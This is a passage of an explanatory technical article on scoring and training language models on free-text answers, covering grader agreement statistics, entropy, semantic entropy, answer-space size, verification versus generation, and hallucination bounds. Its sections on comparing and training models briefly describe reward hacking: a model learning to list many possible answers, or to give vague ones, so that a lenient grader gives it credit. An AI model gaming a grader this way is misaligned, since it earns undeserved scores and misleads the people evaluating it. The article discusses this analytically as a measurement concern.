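# Why free-text answers are harder to optimise and score than fixed labels

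## Labels, free-text answers and rewards

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a short, fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A language model is a program that writes text, and its answer to a question can be a phrase, a paragraph or several pages. Developers have to score both kinds of output to find out how good a program is and often to train it further. They can score a label by comparing it with the right one, but free text has no complete list of right answers, so most methods for scoring it are designed to work without one.

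### From labels to text

For each input, a classifier over K labels computes K numbers, one per label. The softmax function turns these numbers $u_1, \dots, u_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

If a classifier gives four labels the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities fully describe how the classifier might answer. Training usually minimises the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which raises that probability and lowers the others.

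A language model repeats this computation many times over. Its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the loop: the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far and starts again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model would probably draw "Charles" and then, with "Charles" now part of its input, "Darwin". The probability of a whole answer R to a question Q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

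$$P(R \mid Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid Q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8, then "Darwin" 0.9, then the end token 0.95. The answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Since no factor exceeds 1, long answers get small probabilities even when each token is likely; twenty tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.12. In *Text Models*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024) define a language model as a probability distribution over all sequences of tokens. The classifier's four figures are also a probability distribution, but a language model's covers too many sequences to list.

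The same language model can write free text or choose between fixed labels. Jurafsky and Martin turn one into a sentiment classifier by giving it an unfinished statement about the sentiment of a sentence and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token, regardless of what else the model might have written.

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a mapping from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. Its simplest example is a thermostat: the situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. When developers train a language model this way, the situation is the question,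 and the entire answer usually counts as a single action with a single reward. The policy is then the distribution $P(R \mid Q)$ over answers $R$ to the question $Q$.

### One question, asked two ways

Suppose a town council closes a road bridge in March. Inspectors have found a crack in the main girder, the largest of the steel beams that carry the road, and a winter flood has washed away the riverbed under one pier. Either would have been reason enough, and the council acted on both. A test then asks "Why did the bridge close?" and offers four options:

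- (A) Inspectors found that the main girder was cracked.
- (B) A lorry had struck the railing.
- (C) The council could no longer pay the bridge keeper.
- (D) A film crew had hired the bridge.

In the multiple-choice version, the correct response is the letter A. When the test's author removes the options and lets the model write its own answer, the text of option A becomes the reference answer, a known good answer to compare with the model's. Six possible responses follow.

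| Response | Text | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Inspectors found that the main girder was cracked. | Yes |
| First paraphrase | An inspection turned up a crack in the main girder. | Yes |
| Second paraphrase | Its biggest steel beam had begun to split. | Yes |
| Other true cause | A flood had washed out the riverbed under one pier. | Yes |
| Fluent wrong answer | A lorry had struck the railing, so the council closed the bridge for repairs. | No |
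| Negated reference | Inspectors found that the main girder was not cracked. | No |

The second paraphrase shares no words with the reference answer, while the negated reference contains all of them. A grader can't tell from the reference answer that the flood is also a true cause without knowing about the river. The multiple-choice version avoided this problem only because its author left the flood out of the options; including it would have made two options correct.

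### Evaluation as a membership test

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give the problem a compact form. Let S be the answer space, the set of all texts of finite length that a model could output. Let $A_Q$ be the correct set, the part of S that holds the correct answers to question Q. The model receives Q and returns a response R, and evaluation comes down to one yes-or-no question:

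$$R \in A_Q \; ?$$

The formulation assumes that every response is either right or wrong, which is reasonable for the bridge example but much less so for a request for a poem.

With labels, the test is trivial. For the multiple-choice question, $A_Q$ contains only the letter A, so a program checks whether R equals A. The result is the same every time, and the check requires no knowledge of bridges. Some open questions are nearly as easy to score. If exactly one string is correct, a program can simply compare strings. In mathematics, infinitely many expressions equal any given number, but a program can often use fixed rules to establish that two expressions are equal.

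Ordinary language has no such rules. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a correct answer in advance, and similarity in wording to a single reference answer is a poor substitute, because adding "not" to a sentence in $A_Q$ can make it wrong, while two sentences in $A_Q$ may have no words in common. Correct answers may also differ in meaning, like the crack and the flood. Chandak and colleagues faced this problem when they removed the options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two tests of academic knowledge. They kept only questions that two annotators considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, paraphrases aside. This left 493 of 800 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. The 800 had already passed an automatic filter for questions that make sense without their options, so the share kept from the unfiltered set would have been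 smaller.

A reward $r(Q, R)$ is a number for response R to question Q, and developers train the model to increase it. For a factual question, the ideal reward would be 1 if R is in $A_Q$ and 0 if it is not. Developers can compute this reward exactly for labels, but for free text they compute a substitute.

*OmniSapiens* (Ong, Boughorbel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for reading human behaviour that was trained with both kinds of reward. On tasks with labels, such as detecting sarcasm, the reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the right label and 0 otherwise. On tasks with free-text answers, such as explaining somebody's intention in a video, a small separate model converts the response and the reference answer into vectors that represent their meaning. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, rescaled from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. (The full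 reward also includes a bonus for correct formatting and a penalty for excessive length.) The label reward is therefore the membership test. The text reward measures how near the response is to one member of the correct set, so a reward of this kind gives the flood answer no credit for being true.

### How far a grader agrees with people

Any score for free text is a stand-in, so researchers check it against human verdicts. They have people mark a sample of responses, run the automatic grader on the same sample and compare the results. The obvious measure is percentage agreement, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines as the share of responses on which the two verdicts match.

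The rate of agreement with people can make bad graders look good. Chandak and colleagues point out that if 70% of a model's responses are correct, a grader that marks every response "correct" agrees with people 70% of the time. A grader that judges 60% of the responses correctly and guesses at random on the other 40% will get about half of those right, bringing its agreement to about 80%.

Scott's π, a statistic from 1955, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

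$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance level gives 0, and a grader can fall below 0. To get $P_e$ for verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect", take the share of "correct" verdicts from each of the two graders and average them. Call the average m. Two graders who both said "correct" at random with probability m would coincide with probability

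$$P_e = m^2 + (1 - m)^2$$

In the case of the coin-tosser, if half of all verdicts are "correct", then m is 0.5, $P_e$ is 0.5 and π is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is just the share of responses that the grader could really settle. Three other graders, each with 100 responses to mark, show how far the two measures can part:

| Grader | "Correct" according to people | "Correct" according to grader | Agreement | $P_e$ | π |
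|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 20 of 30 wrong answers | 70 | 70 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Marks everything correct | 70 | 100 | 70% | 0.745 | −0.18 |
| Catches none of 10 wrong answers | 90 | 90 | 80% | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The first and third graders have the same percentage agreement, and the third is useless.

A better-known statistic, Cohen's kappa, has the same formula but calculates chance agreement from each grader's own rate of "correct" verdicts instead of the average. It therefore penalises a systematically lenient grader less. The grader that marks everything correct gets a kappa of 0 but a π of −0.18. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used kappa in an early version and switched to π for this reason.

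Their study shows that a grader can do well on percentage agreement and much worse on π. They had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions with short reference answers, and compared thirteen graders, eleven of them language models, with human verdicts. Each human annotator agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, for a π of 0.96. Nearly all the automatic graders also had high percentage agreement, but Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, had agreement well above 80% and a π of 0.59. The grader that checked whether the response exactly equalled a reference answer was 26 points below the human level in percentage agreement and 64 points below it in π. Some graders with more than 90% agreement still gave a model an overall score more than 10 points away from the human score, while graders with a π above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points.

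Harder material lowers all these figures, including agreement between people. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how models should respond to health misinformation, three doctoral students rated 100 responses for quality and agreed with one another at a Scott's π of 0.63 to 0.78. A language model used as a grader gave exactly the same rating as their average, after rounding to half-points, in 73% of cases, for a π of 0.55. Together these figures imply a chance agreement of 0.40, so 73% on its own makes the grader look better than it was. However, Scott's π is harsh on a rating scale because it treats any mismatch as a complete miss, and 87% of the grader's ratings were within half a point of the human average.

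### Comparing finished models and training a model

A developer may want scores to compare existing models or to train a model. Scores can be useful for comparison even if they contain a good deal of error. If a grader is equally strict with every model, all the scores are too low but the ranking is right. Thakur and colleagues found something close to this with a crude rule that marks a response correct if it contains a reference answer. The rule's π was only 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. That correlation was about the same as for GPT-4 Turbo, a far more capable grader.

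Scores have to be more reliable when they are used for training, because the model adapts to them. In each round of the procedure Lambert describes, the model writes several answers to a question, a scoring model rates them, and a parameter update makes the highly rated ones more probable. The procedure cannot distinguish good answers from those the scoring model rated highly by mistake. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version, which limits how far it can change to raise its score.

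Under the crude rule, a response that lists twenty possible reasons for closing the bridge passes if the reference answer is among them. Models that haven't been trained with the rule are unlikely to write such lists, so the rule can rank them well. But if a model produces one during training, the reward makes it more likely to produce another. An agreement figure measured on earlier responses may not hold after training, because training changes the responses.

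Ong and colleagues scored free-text answers differently in training and evaluation. They used cosine similarity as the training reward, then had a language model, GPT-5 nano, judge whether the trained model's answers were true. The accuracy they published was therefore not the score the model had been trained to increase. Chandak and colleagues found that their best graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but they did not study whether this agreement holds when a model is optimised against the graders. They note that a model might get undeserved credit by giving vague answers or several possible answers at once.

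## How many answers are possible, and how many are correct

The multiple-choice version of the bridge question has four possible answers. In free text, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, different texts of exactly twenty tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish that no trained model would produce, so the number of texts a model is likely to write is far smaller. The number of distinct meanings is much smaller again, because many of the remaining texts differ only in wording.

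### Entropy as an effective count

Counting the likely strings requires a measure that takes their probabilities into account. The standard one is entropy. If a model gives its possible answers the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

When N answers are equally probable, H equals $\log_2 N$, so $2^H$ equals N. When the probabilities are unequal, $2^H$ is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally probable answers that would leave the same uncertainty. Four equally probable labels have an entropy of 2 bits, so their effective number is 4. The classifier with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 has an entropy of 1.75 bits and effectively 3.4 labels. A classifier that puts 0.97 on one label and 0.01 on each of the other three has effectively 1.2 labels.

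The entropy of a text is the sum of its tokens' entropies, each averaged over the possible preceding tokens. If the average is 1.5 bits per token, a 20-token text has 30 bits of entropy, so the model is effectively choosing among $2^{30}$ texts, or about one billion. That is far more than four labels, but only one in $10^{85}$ of the possible 20-token strings.

The 1.5 bits is an assumption, and measured values vary widely with the task and the training. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) expresses entropy as a branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. An entropy of 1.5 bits is a branching factor of $2^{1.5}$, or 2.8. The paper compares base models, trained only to predict the next token of existing text, with aligned models, trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. In Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, alignment typically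 divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2.

| Model and task | Branching factor | Bits per token | Effective number of 20-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed figure | 2.83 | 1.5 | 1 billion |
| Base model, writing stories | 4.05 | 2.0 | 1.4 trillion |
| The same model after alignment, writing stories | 2.17 | 1.1 | 5 million |
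| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, science questions | 1.28 | 0.36 | 140 |

The last column raises the branching factor to the twentieth power. It is a rough guide, because the branching factor usually falls as an answer goes on. The science figure also comes from a sampling setting that favours likely tokens. The base version of the same model had a branching factor of 1.31 under that setting, so alignment explains little of why the science figure is low.

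*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports even lower entropies at most positions. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct continued its own chat answers, the median entropy was about 0.03 bits per token, against 2.5 bits when it read ordinary web text. The next token was therefore almost certain at more than half the positions in its own answers. Multiplying the median by twenty doesn't give the entropy of an answer, though, because most of the total comes from the few positions where several continuations are plausible.

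An effective count can be misleading when one answer dominates. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over a billion strings, its effective number of answers is about 11, which is far from both the one answer it usually gives and the billion it occasionally draws from. Estimates from samples also tend to miss rare continuations, so Yang and colleagues advise reading their absolute figures as lower bounds.

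### From strings to meanings

A branching factor counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The effective number of strings is 2.6. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the effective number of meanings is 1.4. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy of the merged distribution semantic entropy.

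With real answers, the difficulty is deciding which ones to merge. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use entailment: one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers have the same meaning, by their test, if each entails the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with random sampling.
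2. A second language model, GPT-3.5, reads the question and a pair of answers and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. It then repeats the comparison in the other direction. It needs the question because "Paris" on its own is not a statement.
3. A program adds each answer to an existing group if the answer and the group's first member entail each other. Otherwise the answer starts a new group.
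4. The program adds up the probabilities in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes their entropy.

In symbols, a meaning c is a set of texts, and its probability is the sum of theirs:

$$P(c \mid Q) = \sum_{R \in c} P(R \mid Q), \qquad SE(Q) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid Q) \log P(c \mid Q)$$

If the model's developer does not reveal token probabilities, the share of the ten answers that falls in each group works about as well.

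In the bridge question, a strict application of the grouping rule separates answers that most readers would call the same. "Inspectors found that the main girder was cracked" and "An inspection turned up a crack in the main girder" entail each other, so they share a group. Both also entail "Its biggest steel beam had begun to split", but that answer doesn't mention an inspection, so it entails neither of them and gets its own group. The answers about the flood and the lorry each form another group.

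Real systems make similar splits. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method of Farquhar and colleagues counted these as two meanings. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty". Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 answers they labelled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage.

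These splits make the count of meanings too high, while small samples make it too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the second problem to that of an ecologist who has caught some animals and wants to know how many species remain unseen. If n answers contain k meanings, and $f_1$ of those meanings occur only once, a simple estimate of the full number is

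$$\frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

If ten answers have four meanings, and two of those meanings occur only once, the estimated total is 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5 meanings. The estimate is undefined when every answer has a different meaning, because the denominator is then zero.

The counts for factual questions are small, even allowing for both errors. Kuhn and colleagues had a model with 30 billion parameters answer each question ten times. On trivia, the ten answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings for questions the model got right and 3.9 for those it got wrong. On questions about a passage, the averages were 1.3 and 1.8.

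More recent models also repeat themselves on open-ended requests. *NoveltyBench* (2025) counts how many of ten answers are distinct and reports an average of about two for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its base version vague requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", fifty times each. The aligned version's answers covered fewer topics in all eight subject areas, and further experiments indicated that its topic was set before it wrote the first token.

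Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the openly released Olmo 3 models through training. They drew sixteen answers to each prompt and used vectors representing the answers' content to estimate the effective number of different meanings. Across fifteen kinds of task, this number fell on average from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models. Variety of wording did not fall with it. On creative writing, one finished model used far more varied word sequences than the base model, but its stories were much more alike in content, so someone counting distinct strings would have wrongly concluded that its answers had become more diverse.

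### How many texts are correct

All these figures describe what a model writes, right or wrong. The best attempt to count only the correct answers comes from translation. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) asked annotators to record every acceptable English translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. The annotators listed interchangeable phrases ("prime minister", "premier", "head of government") and combined them into larger and larger units, so a few hours' work could encode an enormous number of full sentences. When all annotators' work was pooled, the median was about 200 billion translations for an Arabic sentence and 850 billion for a Chinese one.

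These sets contained some ungrammatical sentences and often lacked translations that other people had produced independently. On average, 19% of the words in such a translation from Arabic had to change to match one in the set, and 34% in one from Chinese. About half of these changes were trivial, such as an optional "the" or a choice between "this" and "that". Several hours of skilled work per sentence had therefore not produced a complete and accurate list of correct translations, even though the source text fixes the meaning in advance.

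If every word were one token, there would be about $10^{113}$ possible strings of 24 tokens, and the 850 billion correct translations would be about one in $10^{101}$ of them. Neither number measures how hard the sentence is to translate.

Some questions also have many correct answers that differ in meaning. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 questions with widely varying numbers of acceptable answers, up to 722 for a single question. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) uses the example "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a calendar or a romantic appointment. A model that gives all three answers has high semantic entropy even though it has made no mistake, while a model that repeats the same nonsensical answer has zero semantic entropy.

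Semantic entropy only partly predicts whether an answer is correct. On short factual questions, Farquhar and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings and 50% for guessing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports only 58%, because models often give the popular wrong answer every time.

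### Does a larger space make a task harder?

The argument that free text is harder because its space is exponentially larger can be set out as follows:

1. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.
2. The number of correct answers grows more slowly, so their share of the space shrinks.
3. A learner has to find the correct answers by searching the whole space.
4. Therefore, the larger the space, the harder the task.

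The first premise is true because each additional token multiplies the number of strings by 50,000. The second holds for translation and most factual questions, but not for every task. If the request is to write anything at all, every string of any length is correct.

The third premise is where the argument fails. A learner that tried strings at random would indeed be lost among $10^{94}$ of them. A language model instead makes twenty choices in succession, each informed by the question and the text so far, and its training on existing text has already moved nearly all the probability to fluent strings. What counts for such a model is the share of its own probability that falls on correct answers:

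$$P(R \in A_Q \mid Q) = \sum_{R \in A_Q} P(R \mid Q)$$

For the model that answered "Paris" or "It's Paris" nine times out of ten, this share is 0.9, whatever the size of its vocabulary. Adding 50,000 tokens from a script that the model never uses would multiply the number of twenty-token strings by about a million and make the question no harder. (In training by reward, the same share is the chance that a sampled answer is correct.)

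Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) made a more careful version of the argument in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*. They treated each token as a separate action and suggested that having 32,000 or 50,000 possible actions was a core cause of unstable training. To address this, they restricted the model at each step to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Small language models learned more stably this way than with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. This is good evidence that improbable tokens can harm training. But the restriction removes tokens because they are improbable, so the result supports a concern about how probability is distributed among tokens at least as well as one about vocabulary size.

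The size of the answer space alone does not determine how hard a question is. "What is 17 × 24?" has as many possible free-text answers as any other question, and only a minute share of them ("408", "It's 408") are correct. Yet a model can learn the rule that produces the answer, and a program can check the number. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, while a version with further training solved 93%, although the answer space was the same for both. "Which three-digit number have I just written on this piece of paper?" also has one correct number, and anyone can check it by looking at the paper. But no model can do better than guess among 900 possibilities, because the question contains no information about which number was written.

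A request for any poem has a far larger set of correct answers, but it is easy to satisfy because the model needs to produce only one of them. A model that had memorised one nursery rhyme could succeed every time. For example, Karouzos and colleagues found in creative-writing tests that training reduced the effective number of different stories among sixteen from 6.9 to 2.6, yet a language model used as a grader preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A request for ten unlike poems would be harder, and bigger models are not necessarily better at that kind of task. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that, among instruction-tuned models asked for a story, the larger ones mostly produced less variety.

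The last task has the fewest possible answers. Suppose someone assigns each of a million photographs one of four labels by rolling a four-sided die. A classifier can memorise the photographs it has seen, but on new ones it will be right 25% of the time, however large it is and however long it trains. The task is impossible to learn because the labels have no pattern, even though a quarter of the possible answers are correct and checking them is trivial.

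How an answer can be checked also matters more than how many answers there are to check. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. Infinitely many graphs qualify, but a program can check each one by following the lines to look for a loop. This is easier than deciding whether the graph has the same structure as a reference graph, and it also accepts correct graphs that differ from the reference. The bridge question has only two correct causes, but no such program exists to check answers to it.

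## Whether producing a correct answer is harder than recognising one

Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, but solving one takes much longer. On tasks like this, a grader can be less capable than the model it grades. On some other tasks, recognising a correct answer is as hard as producing one, or harder. Which is harder depends partly on how many answers are correct and whether the producer needs one of them or the full range.

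### Generating, verifying, matching and choosing

Chandak and colleagues distinguish four tasks and imagine a perfect device for each:

| Task | Input | Output | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Question | A correct answer | Names the crack or the flood |
| Verification | Question, response | Whether the response is correct | Accepts the flood, rejects the lorry |
| Matching | Question, response, reference answer | Whether the response means the same as the reference | Accepts a paraphrase of the crack, rejects the flood |
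| Discrimination | Question, options | The correct option | Picks A |

One way to compare two tasks is to ask whether a perfect device for one could also do the other. A verifier can choose between options by checking each one. A device that only chooses can't verify, because it relies on one of the options being correct. Given two wrong options, such as the lorry and the film crew, it would still pick one.

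A verifier can also produce a correct answer by checking candidates until one passes. This takes at most four checks with four labels, but could take $50{,}000^{20}$ with texts of twenty tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, so a larger answer space widens the gap between recognising and producing if the search is blind. But if a language model gives correct answers a fifth of its probability, a perfect verifier needs only five samples on average to find one. Some gaps probably remain with any search strategy. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check, but no method that always finds them quickly.

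Conversely, a generator can check a response when the question has only one correct answer, by producing that answer and comparing the two. If the answer can be worded in many ways, the comparison needs a matcher. The method fails when correct answers differ in meaning. A generator that always names the crack would reject a response that names the flood, so being able to produce one correct answer doesn't imply being able to recognise the others.

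Recognising a correct answer can be harder than producing one. A setter can write a sudoku that has a solution by filling in the whole grid correctly and deleting some of the numbers, but deciding whether somebody else's puzzle has a solution can take a very long search if the grid is large enough. For a yes-or-no question, the two tasks are equally hard, because checking whether "yes" is correct also answers the question. Arithmetic is often similar. Without a reference answer, the obvious way to check that 17 × 24 is 408 is to do the multiplication.

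With a reference answer, a program only has to compare two expressions. It is much harder to write a program that decides without a reference whether an arbitrary expression answers an arbitrary question. For the graph with a closed loop, checking the answer directly is easier than matching it to a reference, because matching requires the program to find a pairing of the two graphs' points that preserves every line. Two graphs of ten points each have 3.6 million possible pairings, though good algorithms avoid trying them all.

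### A generator used as a classifier

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn a generator into a recogniser without assuming that only one answer is correct. Their method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to strings, and accepts a string as valid if its probability is above a threshold. It needs the following definitions:

- $\mathcal{X}$ is a finite set of plausible strings. It consists of the valid strings $V$ and the errors $E$, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are their numbers.
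- $p$ is the distribution that the training text comes from. It contains no errors.
- $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, and $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$ is the probability that the model outputs an error.
- The "is it valid?" test presents, with equal probability, either a string drawn from $p$ or an error drawn uniformly from $E$. The classifier accepts a string x if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong.
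- $A$ is the set of strings that the classifier accepts, and $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce such strings.

The result is a lower bound on the model's error rate:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives that string a probability above $1/|E|$. Each error appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so the model outputs the accepted errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

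The other mistake is to reject a valid string. Let $b$ be the total probability of the rejected strings under $p$. They appear in the test half as often as under $p$, so they contribute $b/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. By the definition of $δ$, the model outputs rejected strings with probability at least $b − δ$. Valid strings contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to this probability, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must come from errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

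The factor of 2 mostly converts the classifier's error scale into the generator's, because a classifier that tosses a coin is wrong half the time, whereas a generator can be wrong every time. The factor therefore doesn't mean that generating is twice as hard as classifying.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364, or 0.0055. (With several questions, the bound uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of errors for any question.) Suppose users ask about 100 people equally often, the training distribution always gives a date, and the model has learned 80 of the birthdays but has never seen the other 20. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for those 20 people, each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier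 rejects every date for these people, including the correct ones, and is wrong on 10% of the test. The table compares this model with two others that know the same 80 birthdays.

| Response to the 20 unknown birthdays | $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.10 | 0.20 | None | 0.20 |
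| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.20 | None | 0 |

The bound is nearly exact for the model that guesses evenly. The model that can abstain answers "I don't know" in 20% of cases where the training distribution would give a date. This raises δ to 0.20 and cancels the rest of the bound, so the bound does not constrain it. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" has a δ of 1 and makes no errors.

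The result therefore concerns models fitted closely to a distribution of text. Fitting tends to make δ small, because if δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted strings by a common factor and then rescaling would fit the training text better. Later training can undo this. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Whether a model learns to answer "I don't know" during this later training depends on how that answer is scored.

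Nobody knows which birthdays a model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of such birthdays from the share of birthday facts that occur exactly once in the training data, since a sample with many such facts probably omits many others. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The formal bound is lower by a further $(35 + 6\ln n)/\sqrt{n}$ for n training examples. With δ at zero, it is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

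A language model can make errors even when the question contains all the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

The size of the answer space has little effect on the bound. It matters only through $|V|/|E|$, which is already 0.0055 for birthdays, so adding billions of wrong answers could raise the bound by no more than that. If there are as many valid strings as errors, the bound is useless. For multiple-choice questions with C options, exactly one of them correct, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound of

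$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

where opt is the lowest test error that any model of the same type could achieve as a classifier, with any threshold. The factor in front of opt is 1 for two options, 1.5 for four, and close to 2 for very many. By this measure, going from four labels to an unlimited number raises the guaranteed error by at most a third.

### Producing one answer without knowing the rest

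A generator can do much better if it doesn't have to imitate a whole distribution. Suppose someone chooses a whole number i and shows a learner 12, 18 and 30, which are all multiples of i. Then i could be 1, 2, 3 or 6. The learner can't tell whether 8 is valid, because that depends on i. But it can safely produce 36, 42 and 48, because multiples of 6 are valid in all four cases.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that something similar is possible very generally. An adversary picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. If the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be put in a numbered list, an algorithm exists that after some finite time outputs only new, valid strings, which are those in the language. Identifying the language is impossible for most such collections, so here producing valid strings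 is easier than knowing which strings are valid.

The algorithm achieves this by narrowing its output, and may end up using only a small part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could also have breadth, meaning that it can eventually output every valid string it hasn't seen. They proved that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators that includes next-token predictors can't do this without making errors. This fits the result on birthdays, because the errors come from having to cover all the valid strings, and a model that has to give only one correct answer can avoid them. Kalavasis and colleagues also found that breadth without errors is possible for every countable collection if the generator is given invalid strings, labelled as such, as well as valid ones.

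An algorithm may be unable to avoid errors when the collection of possible target languages is uncountable. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, show that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection for which that is the lowest long-run rate any algorithm can achieve. For another collection, every algorithm can be prevented by an adversary from ever producing a correct string for some target language. Such collections have little practical relevance, because computer programs can be put in a numbered list, and so can the languages they recognise.

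All these results are about the worst case. The possibility results guarantee success after a finite number of examples but put no general limit on that number, and the impossibility results hold even if the learner fails on only one language in the collection.

### What one correct answer reveals

When examples are limited, it matters what each one reveals. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework. A learner sees a random sample of questions and must, with high probability, produce a predictor that is wrong on at most a small share ε of new ones. Each question has between one and ℓ correct answers, and the predictor may give any of them. A rule assigns every question its set of correct answers. The learner knows which rules are possible but not which one is true.

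Hanneke and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback:

- **Full set.** The learner sees all the correct answers to each training question.
- **Yes or no.** The learner proposes an answer and finds out whether it is correct, as when a program checks a proof.
- **Demonstration.** The learner sees one correct answer, chosen by somebody else. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example answers, uses data of this kind.

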